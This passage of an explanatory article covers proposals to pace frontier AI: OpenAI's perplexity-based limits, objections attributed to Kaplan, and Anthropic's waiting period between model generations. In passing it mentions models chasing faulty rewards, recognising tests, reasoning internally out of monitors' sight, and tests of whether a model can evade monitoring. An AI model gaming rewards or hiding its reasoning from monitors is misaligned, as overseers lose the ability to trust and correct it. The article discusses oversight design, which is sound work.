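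| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. thezvi similarly argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly three years of progress.

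Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, and thinks that a limit on pretraining alone would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where faulty rewards can teach a model to chase scores. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining misbehaved less. The small Haiku 5.5 got 3.19 on an automated misalignment score, where lower is better, and the much larger Fable 5.2 got 2.67. Kaplan acknowledges that this is weak evidence that larger models are safer, because models have also become better at recognising tests.

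Total training computation would be an imperfect substitute. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, the threshold California's 2025 AI safety law uses to define a frontier model.

These objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only measure, but OpenAI proposed using it with others, and it is relevant to oversight. Companies monitor models partly by reading the reasoning they write out before answering. Kaplan accepts that models with stronger pretraining can do more of this reasoning internally, where monitors can't read it. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on this problem. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says companies might have to develop, for example, a successor to today's reasoning monitors before passing that limit.

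International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki's plan doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so companies' figures aren't directly comparable. The technology outlet InfoCom reports that OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. A common test would need secret text that no company had trained on, and an outside body to run it.

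Kaplan would combine several measures: benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before the company uses a new model to develop its successor.

### A waiting period between generations

Anthropic has adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

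A rule that each model must wait a fixed time before helping to build the next doesn't require anyone to measure capability precisely. It also matters more as the loop gets faster. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, however fast the research becomes, and a 90-day wait allows at most four.

At today's pace, the delay has much less effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls 14 days plainly inadequate and considers a case where AI reaches a critical level of capability after six more generations. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, and six of 90 days to almost a year and a half. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models can continue the research while the newest model is on hold.

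Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to do similar work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides when it is ready to resume.

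Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments to negotiate with those states while restricting their access to advanced chips. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support.

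Embedded evaluators could check compliance with the 14-day rule using records of which model ran which job. They would also have to judge what each job was for, because alignment, security and safety work are exempt. The same result can serve both exempt and restricted work. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a more useful researcher.
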